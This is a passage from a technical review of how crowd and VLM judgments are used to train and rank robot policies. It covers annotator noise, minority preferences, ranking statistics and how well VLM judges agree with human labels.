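| Xue and colleagues | 100 scripted | One | Simulated robots |
| Chhan and colleagues | 7 to 150 scripted | One from every annotator | Simulated robots |
| Erskine and colleagues | 4 scripted | Varied | Small games, diabetes simulator |
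| Hosseini and colleagues | 4 or 5 scripted | One | Simulated robots |

Most of these scripted annotators make independent mistakes at a steady rate, as the methods assume. Real annotators get tired, copy each other and misread instructions in the same way, so the reported gains are probably an upper estimate.

### Three answers per pair or three times as many pairs

A researcher who can collect 3,000 answers can ask three people about each of 1,000 pairs or one person about each of 3,000. If each person is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, the first option gives 1,000 majority-vote labels that are 89.6% accurate, and the second gives 3,000 labels that are 80% accurate.

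The value of $n$ labels is roughly $n(2p-1)^2$, because each label's signal is proportional to its edge over guessing and random noise averages out with the square root of $n$. At 80% accuracy, the single answers are worth 3,000 × 0.36 = 1,080 and the majority votes 1,000 × 0.63 = 627, so voting loses about 42% of the value. At 60% accuracy it loses 27%. By this measure, spreading the answers over more comparisons is better at any accuracy above chance.

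Chen and colleagues found the same in a simulation with 100 items and 100 scripted annotators whose accuracy averaged 67%. Each row of the table uses 4,000 answers, and each score is the share of item pairs that the final ranking orders correctly.

| Different pairs | Answers per pair | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 84.9% | 94.6% |
| 400 | 10 | 80.4% | 89.4% |
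| 200 | 20 | 74.8% | 80.3% |

Collecting one answer per pair distinguished good annotators from bad almost as well as collecting twenty. The correlation between estimated and true accuracies was 0.95 with one answer and 0.97 with twenty, because items that recurred across pairs provided the information that repeated questions would have.

Both comparisons assume that new pairs are free, which is nearly true in a simulator. On a real robot, someone has to reset the scene and run two rollouts for every new pair. If producing a pair costs $c$ times as much as one answer, three answers per pair are the better buy once

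$$\frac{0.63}{c+3} > \frac{0.36}{c+1}$$

which happens when $c$ exceeds about 1.7. Two rollouts on a real arm take minutes and an answer takes seconds, so repeated answers usually make sense there.

Repeated judgments also make sense if the training algorithm is sensitive to errors. Some of the algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested in 2021 performed poorly when 10% of the answers were wrong, and such an algorithm may learn more from 1,000 fairly clean labels than from 3,000 noisy ones. Repeated judgments are also useful for a test set, where each answer has to be right on its own because nothing averages out the mistakes.

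A researcher who wants majority votes from three annotators can save money by asking the third only when the first two disagree. Two annotators who are each correct 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs, so this takes 2.32 answers per pair on average and gives the same labels as always asking three. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) addresses the general problem of dividing a budget among workers of differing reliability and pairs of differing ambiguity. A plan for dividing the budget needs a limit on answers per pair, because two equally good rollouts would otherwise keep using up answers without producing a winner.

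### When disagreement is not error

The case for filtering towards the consensus runs as follows:

1. Each pair has one right answer.
2. Most annotators are right more often than wrong.
3. Their mistakes are independent, so agreement is evidence of being right.
4. An annotator who keeps disagreeing with the rest is therefore probably unreliable.
5. Her answers would do the reward model more harm than good.
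6. The researcher should discount, discard or reverse them.

The argument is sound for tasks like the left turn that Yuan and colleagues used to test their filter, where written rules settled most pairs. But it assumes that annotators err independently, which may not hold when they share a misreading. Dissenting answers also may not do harm, because even an annotator with 60% accuracy adds a little information if the researcher weights her answers properly. For questions of taste, the argument's first premise is false.

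Suppose seven of ten annotators care most about hygiene in the toast task and three care most about neatness. The two criteria favour different rollouts on 40% of pairs, and each annotator follows their own criterion 95% of the time. If the hygienic answer counts as correct, the three are right on 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59% of pairs. Someone who judged hygiene with 95% accuracy on one pair in five and guessed on the rest would get the same score. A vote weighted by the log-odds of each annotator's accuracy would give each of the three about an eighth of a hygiene-minded annotator's weight. If the criteria conflicted on 60% of pairs, the three would be right on 41%, and the vote would treat their answers as evidence for the opposite choice.

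Every method in this section has some version of this flaw. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a persistent dissenter's answers could override a legitimate minority view. Keeping every label doesn't solve the problem either. A reward model trained on all ten annotators' answers would predict that people prefer the hygienic rollout about 68% of the time when the criteria conflict, and a policy trained to maximise that model's score would choose the hygienic behaviour every time.

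Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, faced a related problem with chatbot users who choose between answers from a stronger and a weaker model. They estimate each user's attentiveness from how often she picks the stronger model's answer. A user who does so 60% of the time may be fully attentive and prefer that model only slightly, or she may always prefer it but pay attention only a fifth of the time and choose at random otherwise. Her choices alone can't distinguish the two cases, so Cai and Li assume that all users would prefer the stronger model equally often if they paid attention. An attentive user who likes both models equally would then appear to choose at random.

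**Finding the groups.** Members of a coherent minority agree with each other more often than careless annotators do. In the toast example, two neatness-minded annotators give the same answer on 90.5% of pairs, while two people who guess on four pairs in five agree on about 52%. Repeating questions also helps tell the two apart, as in *RobotEQ 3.0*, though neither test can rule out a shared misunderstanding.

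Chhan and colleagues tried to find such groups automatically. Of 15 scripted annotators judging a simulated one-legged robot, 11 preferred it to move forward fast and 4 preferred it to jump high. Early in training, a spectral weight of roughly zero separated the two groups, with the minority below it, so the ordinary spectral vote would have counted the minority's answers as votes for the opposite choice. With 150 annotators split 110 to 40, a standard clustering method found two groups without being given the number of groups in advance. A separate vote within each group then produced labels that were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority.

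The split disappeared later in training because the robot's fast attempts were by then also its high ones, so both groups preferred the same rollouts. A researcher looking for minority preferences therefore has to include pairs on which the goals conflict, and finding one cluster doesn't show that everyone wants the same thing. The experiment was also an easy case, with two clear goals and annotators who all judged the same 100 pairs.

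**Learning separate rewards.** Once the groups are known, the researcher can train a reward model for each. Hosseini and colleagues also describe PrefMoE, a 2026 method that learns several reward models at once and blends them differently for each rollout, without assigning annotators to groups. Separate models suit a household robot, which can follow its owner's preference. Their main drawback is that each model has less data to train on. If ten people give 50 answers each, a minority of three supplies only 150, and a model trained on so few may serve them worse than the majority's model would.

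**Deciding whose preference counts.** A robot in a shared kitchen can carry the toast only one way at a time, so learning a separate reward for each group postpones the decision. Someone still has to choose whether to follow the majority, balance the groups, or protect whoever would be worst off. A hospital may decide that infection control comes first, in which case a preference for neatness over hygiene counts as an error. In a care home, residents' answers might count for more than those of staff or of crowdworkers who will never encounter the robot.

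A researcher should decide how to combine conflicting judgments before collecting answers, since the choice determines whom to recruit and what the instructions should say. If she leaves it to the software, the largest group of annotators determines the label, and on a crowd platform, which group is largest depends on who happened to accept the task that day. Publishing the individual answers with anonymous annotator codes, rather than only the combined labels, lets anyone who disagrees with her choice combine them differently.

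## Ranking robot policies from crowd judgments

A ranking reduces thousands of judgments to one score per policy. Random mistakes and shared biases affect some of those judgments, and how often they do depends partly on whether the annotators watch videos or stand next to the robot.

### Remote workers and simulated robots

*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir et al., ICLR 2026) compares policies in simulated scenes rebuilt from existing robot videos, so nobody has to reset a real robot between attempts. Gemini, Google's vision-language model, outlines the robot and the objects in one frame and estimates each object's mass and friction. Other software turns the outlines into 3D shapes, works out the camera's position and paints in the background. The researchers also tune the simulated arm until it follows the path recorded in the video. Each step can introduce errors. For example, if Gemini underestimates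 a cup's friction, the cup may slip when a real gripper would have held it, and annotators will blame the policy.

The six policies were Octo, RoboVLM, SpatialVLA, CogAct, X-VLA and π0. All are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The automatic scores cover scenes from three video collections, but the human ranking covers only scenes from Bridge, a collection that developers often use to train such policies. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed the entry quiz watched two anonymous clips side by side. Both robots had the same instruction and starting conditions. The workers described each attempt and then chose a winner or a tie.

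Jangir and colleagues dropped the ties and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining answers. π0 and X-VLA ranked above the other four policies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a VLM judge (a vision-language model that scores or compares robot videos), ranked all six policies in the same order as the humans did.

Jangir and colleagues give the dataset's size as 8,749 comparisons in the main text but 7,104 in the appendix, perhaps because the appendix describes an earlier stage of collection. They are also inconsistent about which policy has by far the highest automatic score on scenes from RH20T, one of the other two collections, naming RoboVLM in one place and Octo in another.

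Jangir and colleagues tested only one task on a real robot, putting a carrot on a plate, with three of the six policies. RoboVLM and SpatialVLA succeeded both in simulation and in reality, and Octo failed in both. The real test left out the two top policies, and random guessing would match all three real outcomes one time in eight. Jangir and colleagues argue that accurately recreating many scenes in the real world is very hard, and that the benchmark is meant to avoid this work. That is a fair reason to run few real tests, but so few tests provide little evidence that the ranking would hold on real robots.

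For *R2S-Eval*, Wang and colleagues ran a much larger check, trying six policies 20 times on each of seven real tasks, for 840 attempts. Success rates in their simulation differed from the real ones by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the overall order of the policies was the same. However, they had scanned most of the objects and adjusted the simulation for each task, and they trained a separate copy of each policy on simulated data. Their result therefore doesn't show that scenes built automatically from a single video frame are equally reliable.

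### Judging beside the robot

In *RoboArena*, evaluators at seven universities ran the policies on their own robot arms, all of the same type. An evaluator asked a central server for two policies, which it picked at random, and the server sent only their network addresses. She arranged a scene, wrote an instruction, ran one policy, put the objects back and ran the other. She then scored each attempt's progress from 0 to 100, chose the one she preferred and explained why.

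To test the ranking, Atreya and colleagues had evaluators run the other five policies on the same task after each comparison and score those too, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The reference ranking ordered the policies by their average progress scores. Rankings based on the 612 preferences correlated with it better than did rankings from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. In random subsets of the data, about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

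This test favours *RoboArena* somewhat, because the preferences and the reference scores came from the same evaluators on the same tasks, while the conventional evaluation used different tasks. The test also cannot reveal a bias that affects both preferences and progress scores. Atreya and colleagues did not test what happens when evaluators answer at random or try to manipulate the ranking.

Letting evaluators choose their own tasks creates a problem for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which treats every comparison as equally informative. If a task is too hard for both policies, the answer reveals little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that each comparison belongs to one of $T$ hidden groups of tasks:

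$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nu_t\, \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\left[1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in group $t$, $\tau_t$ is the group's difficulty, $\theta_A$ is policy A's general ability, and $\psi_{A,t}$ is its strength or weakness on that group. Each term is the probability that A solves the task and B does not. This model matched the reference ranking best. But its default setting has 60 groups, so seven policies need 420 values of $\psi$, and 612 comparisons are too few to determine them all. The software therefore penalises large values of $\psi$.

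Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, took the same approach to a larger scale. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, they collected 5,699 comparisons of eight AI systems on four kinds of robot. They hired up to 30 full-time operators, who worked at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. After an initial round, software chose pairs of systems whose relative strength was still uncertain. With this method, the ranking reached about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, compared with about 1,000 when pairs were chosen evenly.

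Operators recorded preferences, but the main ranking uses only whether each attempt succeeded:

$$P(\text{policy } p \text{ succeeds on task } t) = \sigma(\theta_p - \beta_t)$$

The model initializes the task's difficulty $\beta_t$ from the operator's rating on a scale from 1 to 10, then adjusts it based on the results. If both policies fail, the model raises the difficulty estimate, whereas a preference model would record only a tie or a choice between two failures.

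The results also show that a policy ranking for one kind of robot may be a poor guide to the ranking for another. Nguyen and colleagues trained five policies further on tasks for each kind of robot and ranked them separately for each. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.24, close to the average of 0.25 expected from four random rankings.

### What an operator and a remote viewer can see

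| | Operator beside the robot | Remote viewer of two clips |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden faults | Can walk around the table, listen for a collision or test whether a lid is tight | Sees only what the camera recorded |
| Comparing attempts | Sees one after the other and has to remember the first | Can see both at once and replay them |
| Starting conditions | Knows roughly how well she put the objects back | Relies on the researcher, though a simulator can repeat them exactly |
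| Cost of a second opinion | Another person has to be present | Another worker can watch the same clips |

An operator can lean over to check whether the toast is touching the table behind the plate. A remote annotator can replay the video to see the gripper slip, which the operator may have missed while watching the plate. Collecting judgments from both would combine these advantages, and a large gap between their judgments would suggest that the video leaves out something important.

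Evaluators may consider more than what the instruction asks for. Atreya and colleagues let evaluators decide what made a policy better. In 11% of comparisons, the preferred policy's progress score was equal to or lower than the other's. Evaluators explained some of these choices by saying that one robot moved more decisively, hesitated less or succeeded on the first try.

*RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how such evaluators judge. Its fixed scoring rules start a completed task at 5 points and an incomplete one at up to 4, depending on progress. The rules then subtract points for harm, repeated tries, and leaving the scene in a state from which the robot could not finish.

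When one *RoboArena* attempt succeeded and the other failed, this score agreed with the evaluator 91% of the time. The disagreements were over what counts as success. For example, an evaluator might count lifting an object even if the robot then dropped it. When evaluators considered two successful attempts equally good, the score produced a tie only 35% of the time, mostly because it deducted points for retries and minor harm, which evaluators seem to have given little weight.

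### Random answers blur a ranking

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers are coin flips and the rest follow a true preference $p$. The observed preference is

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p' - \frac12 = (1-\varepsilon)\left(p - \frac12\right)$$

If 20% of answers are random, as in the earlier three-policy example, an 80% preference appears as 74%, so the lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 24. The number of comparisons needed to distinguish a small lead from chance grows with the inverse square of the lead, so this 20% reduction raises it by a factor of $1/0.8^2$, or about 1.6.

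| Random answers | 80% preference appears as | 55% preference appears as | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 55% | 1× |
| 10% | 77% | 54.5% | 1.2× |
| 20% | 74% | 54% | 1.6× |
| 50% | 65% | 52.5% | 4× |

If raters truly prefer one policy over another 55% of the time, about 384 clean comparisons are needed to shrink the margin of error to the size of the lead over 50%. If 20% of the answers are random, about 600 are needed.

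The ranking is reliable only if random answers affect all policies equally. Suppose policies A, B and C have strengths 4, 3 and 1, and researchers compare A and B only with C. A should win 80% of its comparisons and B 75%. If careless workers happen to judge only A's clips, making 20% of the answers about A random, A wins 74% and falls behind B. Researchers can largely prevent this by assigning pairs to workers at random. They need to be especially careful when software picks the pairs during collection, because the available workers may change from day to day.

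### A shared taste for smooth motion can reverse it

Suppose a jerky policy for the toast task gets the toast onto the plate in 70% of attempts, and a smooth one does so in 50%. Every annotator prefers a success to a failure. When both attempts succeed or both fail, the annotators have to choose on some other basis.

| Outcome | Share of pairs | Jerky policy's wins if choices split evenly | Jerky policy's wins if everyone prefers smooth motion |
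|---|---|---|---|
| Only the jerky policy succeeds | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Only the smooth policy succeeds | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Both succeed or both fail | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 60% | 35% |

The smoother but less successful policy now wins 65% of comparisons, although nobody preferred a failure to a success. The order reverses when annotators choose the smoother robot in more than 70% of the pairs with matching outcomes. Collecting more answers makes the researcher more certain of the wrong order, because the 95% interval around 65% narrows from about 9 points either way with 100 answers to about 1 point with 10,000.

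If the study is meant to measure which robot people would rather watch, ranking the smooth policy first is correct. The result is an error only if the researcher presents it as a ranking of how well the policies complete the task.

Style matters most when policies usually fail. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons, no system succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any of six task categories. If one policy succeeds 13% of the time and another 6%, both fail in 82% of comparisons, so a forced choice mostly measures which failure looks better. Ranking by success avoids this but gives no credit to a robot that nearly finished.

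A researcher can reduce the bias by asking separately whether each robot completed the task, and by offering a "tie" button for equal outcomes. If the annotators in the example used the button for every pair with matching outcomes, the jerky policy would win 70% of the remaining comparisons. She can also measure how smoothly each robot moved from its joint records and add that to the model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(s_i - s_j + \gamma\,(m_A - m_B)\right)$$

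Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores of the policies that produced clips A and B, $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the clips' measured smoothness, and $\gamma$ is how strongly smoothness sways the annotators. The scores estimate how the policies would compare if they moved equally smoothly. This works only if each policy's smoothness varies between attempts, because otherwise the model cannot separate the effect of smoothness from that of policy quality.

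### Many answers from one annotator

A ranking's confidence intervals should reflect how much it might change with different annotators. Jangir and colleagues use what statisticians call a robust or "sandwich" estimate of uncertainty:

$$V = H^{-1} S H^{-1}, \qquad S = \sum_c U_c U_c^\top$$

$H$ measures how precisely the comparisons determine the scores. $U_c$ measures how far answer $c$ differed from the model's prediction and which policy the answer favoured. This estimate remains valid if answers vary more or less than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. But it assumes that the answers are independent, because the sum treats each one separately.

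Because one person's habits affect all of her answers, a clustered estimate adds up each annotator's deviations before squaring them:

$$S_{\text{clustered}} = \sum_k \Big(\sum_{c \in k} U_c\Big)\Big(\sum_{c \in k} U_c\Big)^\top$$

where $k$ runs over annotators.

Suppose 50 workers each compare the same two policies 20 times, giving 1,000 answers. Half of all potential workers like speed and choose the faster policy 70% of the time, and the other half choose it 30% of the time. Treating the answers as independent gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. But the result also depends on how many of the 50 workers happen to like speed, so the correct margin is 6.2 points. The 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 250 answers from 250 different people.

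Answers about the same scene are related too. The 70 Bridge scenes and 15 possible pairs of policies give 1,050 combinations, so if each policy ran once per scene, the 8,749 comparisons average about eight answers per combination. Suppose policy A does visibly better in 40 scenes and policy B in 30, and all eight viewers of each scene agree. A wins 57% of the 560 answers, and treating these answers as independent gives an interval of 53% to 61%. But they cover only 70 scenes. An interval based on the number of scenes is 46% to 69%, which includes an even split, and having more people watch the same clips would not narrow it.

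The researcher can account for both effects with a bootstrap. She draws annotators and scenes at random with replacement, keeps all the answers for each one, refits the ranking, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval. This interval is still unreliable with only a handful of annotators, because they are too few to show how much people differ. Nguyen and colleagues' operators made about 190 comparisons each if all 30 took part equally. The formula for the study's main ranking has terms for the policy and the task but none for the operator.

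The problem is most extreme when one VLM gives every answer. For *R2S-Eval*, Wang and colleagues had eight VLM judges rank the same six policies, with up to 2,000 comparisons per pair of policies. They calculated intervals by resampling the answers within each pair. The policies' scores add up to 100, and in the simulation of the team's own robot, the intervals were less than 2 points wide on average. Yet X-VLA's score ranged from 25.5 to 34.5 depending on the judge. Three judges ranked X-VLA first, and the other five ranked π0.5 first. The narrow intervals show only that each judge's ranking is stable.

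### VLM judges against human majorities

A VLM judge that could replace human annotators would be useful because it can compare thousands of videos without fatigue. In *R2S-Eval*, the VLM first describes each video, covering smoothness, continuity, task success and control of force, then reads two descriptions and chooses the better robot. Wang and colleagues compared these choices with the majority vote of their three annotators on 200 pairs per setting. The eight judges matched the majority on 82.9% of pairs from LIBERO and 91.9% of pairs from the simulation of the team's own robot.

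If the three annotators made independent mistakes equally often, their rates of unanimous answers imply that a fourth person like them would match the majority on about 91% of LIBERO pairs and 92% of the others. By this estimate, the VLM judges match the majority clearly less often than a person would on LIBERO pairs, and about as often on the others. When Wang and colleagues swapped the order of the videos in the non-LIBERO pairs, the judges kept their choice in 91.5% of cases. On close pairs, the judges slightly favoured whichever video came first.

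People and VLMs also received nearly the same instruction, which was to count smooth, continuous and steady actions in a robot's favour and jerky or hesitant ones against it. High agreement therefore shows that the VLMs can apply this instruction much as people do, but not whether the instruction gives smoothness too much weight, because any such bias would affect both groups.

Researchers can also be too generous when they interpret differences from a reference ranking. Wang and colleagues treat a close match between the VLM ranking and the success rates as evidence of reliability. But on LIBERO, π0.5 scored higher than X-VLA despite succeeding slightly less often, and they attribute this to π0.5's better execution. Both interpretations may be right, but if a match counts as evidence of reliability and a mismatch as extra insight, no result could count against the VLM judge. Human votes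 comparing the two policies would test the second interpretation.

*RoboGrade* is a harder and more recent test. In November 2026, Navasardyan and colleagues gave eleven VLMs 2,301 clips from 23 collections and asked about completion, harm, retries and whether the robot could still finish. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised more of the failed attempts (88%, compared with Claude's 84%). Claude correctly judged more than 93% of the clips without harm, but only about a third of those with severe harm.

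The top five VLM judges often made the same mistakes. On clips from ARMBench, a collection of package-handling recordings, all five said that the robot had completed the task in 21 of the 33 cases where it had failed. If their errors had been independent, each judge would have had to miss about 91% of failures to produce that much overlap. ARMBench was one of the hardest collections, so its results don't describe VLM judges in general. But all five were also wrong on 63 of 132 clips with severe harm, and on 141 of 279 clips in which the robot retried three or more times.

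Voting did not correct these shared mistakes. When Navasardyan and colleagues combined the five judges' answers, the combined answers were better than Claude's alone on whether a failed robot could still finish, but worse on completion, harm and retries.

### Checking the human labels

When human labels are the reference for testing a VLM judge, a few hundred of them determine whether the judge is used for many thousands of comparisons. Suppose the judge and the labels are each correct on 90% of two-way questions. If their errors are independent, they agree on only 82% of pairs, which understates the judge's accuracy, and even a perfect judge would score only 90%. If the judge and the annotators make the same errors, the judge can score 100% while being wrong on a tenth of the pairs.

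Navasardyan and colleagues found signs of weak human labels. Two annotators compared 200 pairs of attempts and agreed on 88%. A review of cases where the annotators disagreed with the researchers' own score showed that people had sometimes missed a brief retry or a harmful event. VLM judges have trouble with these same events, so a test based on people's overall preferences could miss the judges' main weakness.

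OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol drafted the labels in *RoboGrade*, and people reviewed about half. Reviewers changed the completion label on 27% of the clips that automatic checks had flagged. They also reviewed 400 random clips that the checks had passed, and changed at least one label on 10% of them. At that rate, a reviewer would change a label on about 115 of the 1,145 unreviewed clips. The number of clips with wrong labels may be higher, because reviewers could see the draft labels and may have accepted some mistakes. Some of the 33 "failures" on ARMBench might therefore be errors in the reference labels, though probably not most.

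To build a reference set, researchers should have people label the clips before seeing any VLM's answer. It also helps to ask about drops, collisions and retries separately, with slow playback and every available camera view, since a single overall preference can hide a missed event. If the VLM and the human label disagree, a new person should review the clip without knowing which answer came from the VLM. A random sample of the clips on which they agree needs the same review, as does a random sample of those on which all the human annotators agree.

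### Why a matching ranking is weak evidence

In *RobotArena ∞*, people and Gemini ranked six policies in exactly the same order. Six policies can be ordered in 720 ways, so the match is very unlikely to be pure chance. If π0 and X-VLA were obviously better than the rest, however, only 48 of those orders would be plausible. More importantly, a ranking can be right even if many of the judgments behind it are wrong.

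Suppose a VLM judge compares every pair of policies about 580 times, as people did on average in *RobotArena ∞*. Suppose also that the better policy always makes the better attempt, but the judge chooses that attempt only 60% of the time. For each pair of policies, the judge would usually choose the better one in 56% to 64% of comparisons. That is far enough above 50% to rank all six policies correctly almost every time, even though the judge is wrong in 40% of individual comparisons.

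Jangir and colleagues averaged even more before comparing the rankings. Gemini scored each frame of an attempt, and they averaged the scores over the last 30% of frames and then across scenes. Gemini also received the simulator's record of where the objects were, so the result is only weak evidence of how it would judge ordinary video of a real robot.

In one set of scenes, a high score meant little. Octo slowly lowered its arm onto the workbench and succeeded only because the object happened to be in the way, yet it scored higher than policies that had made longer but unsuccessful attempts. A person who read the instruction literally might have given Octo the same credit, so comparing its score with human scores might not have exposed the problem.

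Jangir and colleagues could use their existing data to test individual judgments by checking, for each pair of clips that people compared, whether Gemini gave the higher score to the one people preferred. They would need to report results separately for pairs in which only one robot succeeded and pairs with matching outcomes, since a judge could do well on the first kind and no better than chance on the second.

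How much a VLM judge's errors matter depends on how the judge is used. A judge that is right slightly more often than not can rank policies that differ clearly, provided its errors don't favour one of them. If a researcher uses the same judge to choose training examples or to decide whether a robot damaged something, each error matters, and the judge's agreement with the human ranking of six policies gives her almost no information about how many errors to expect.
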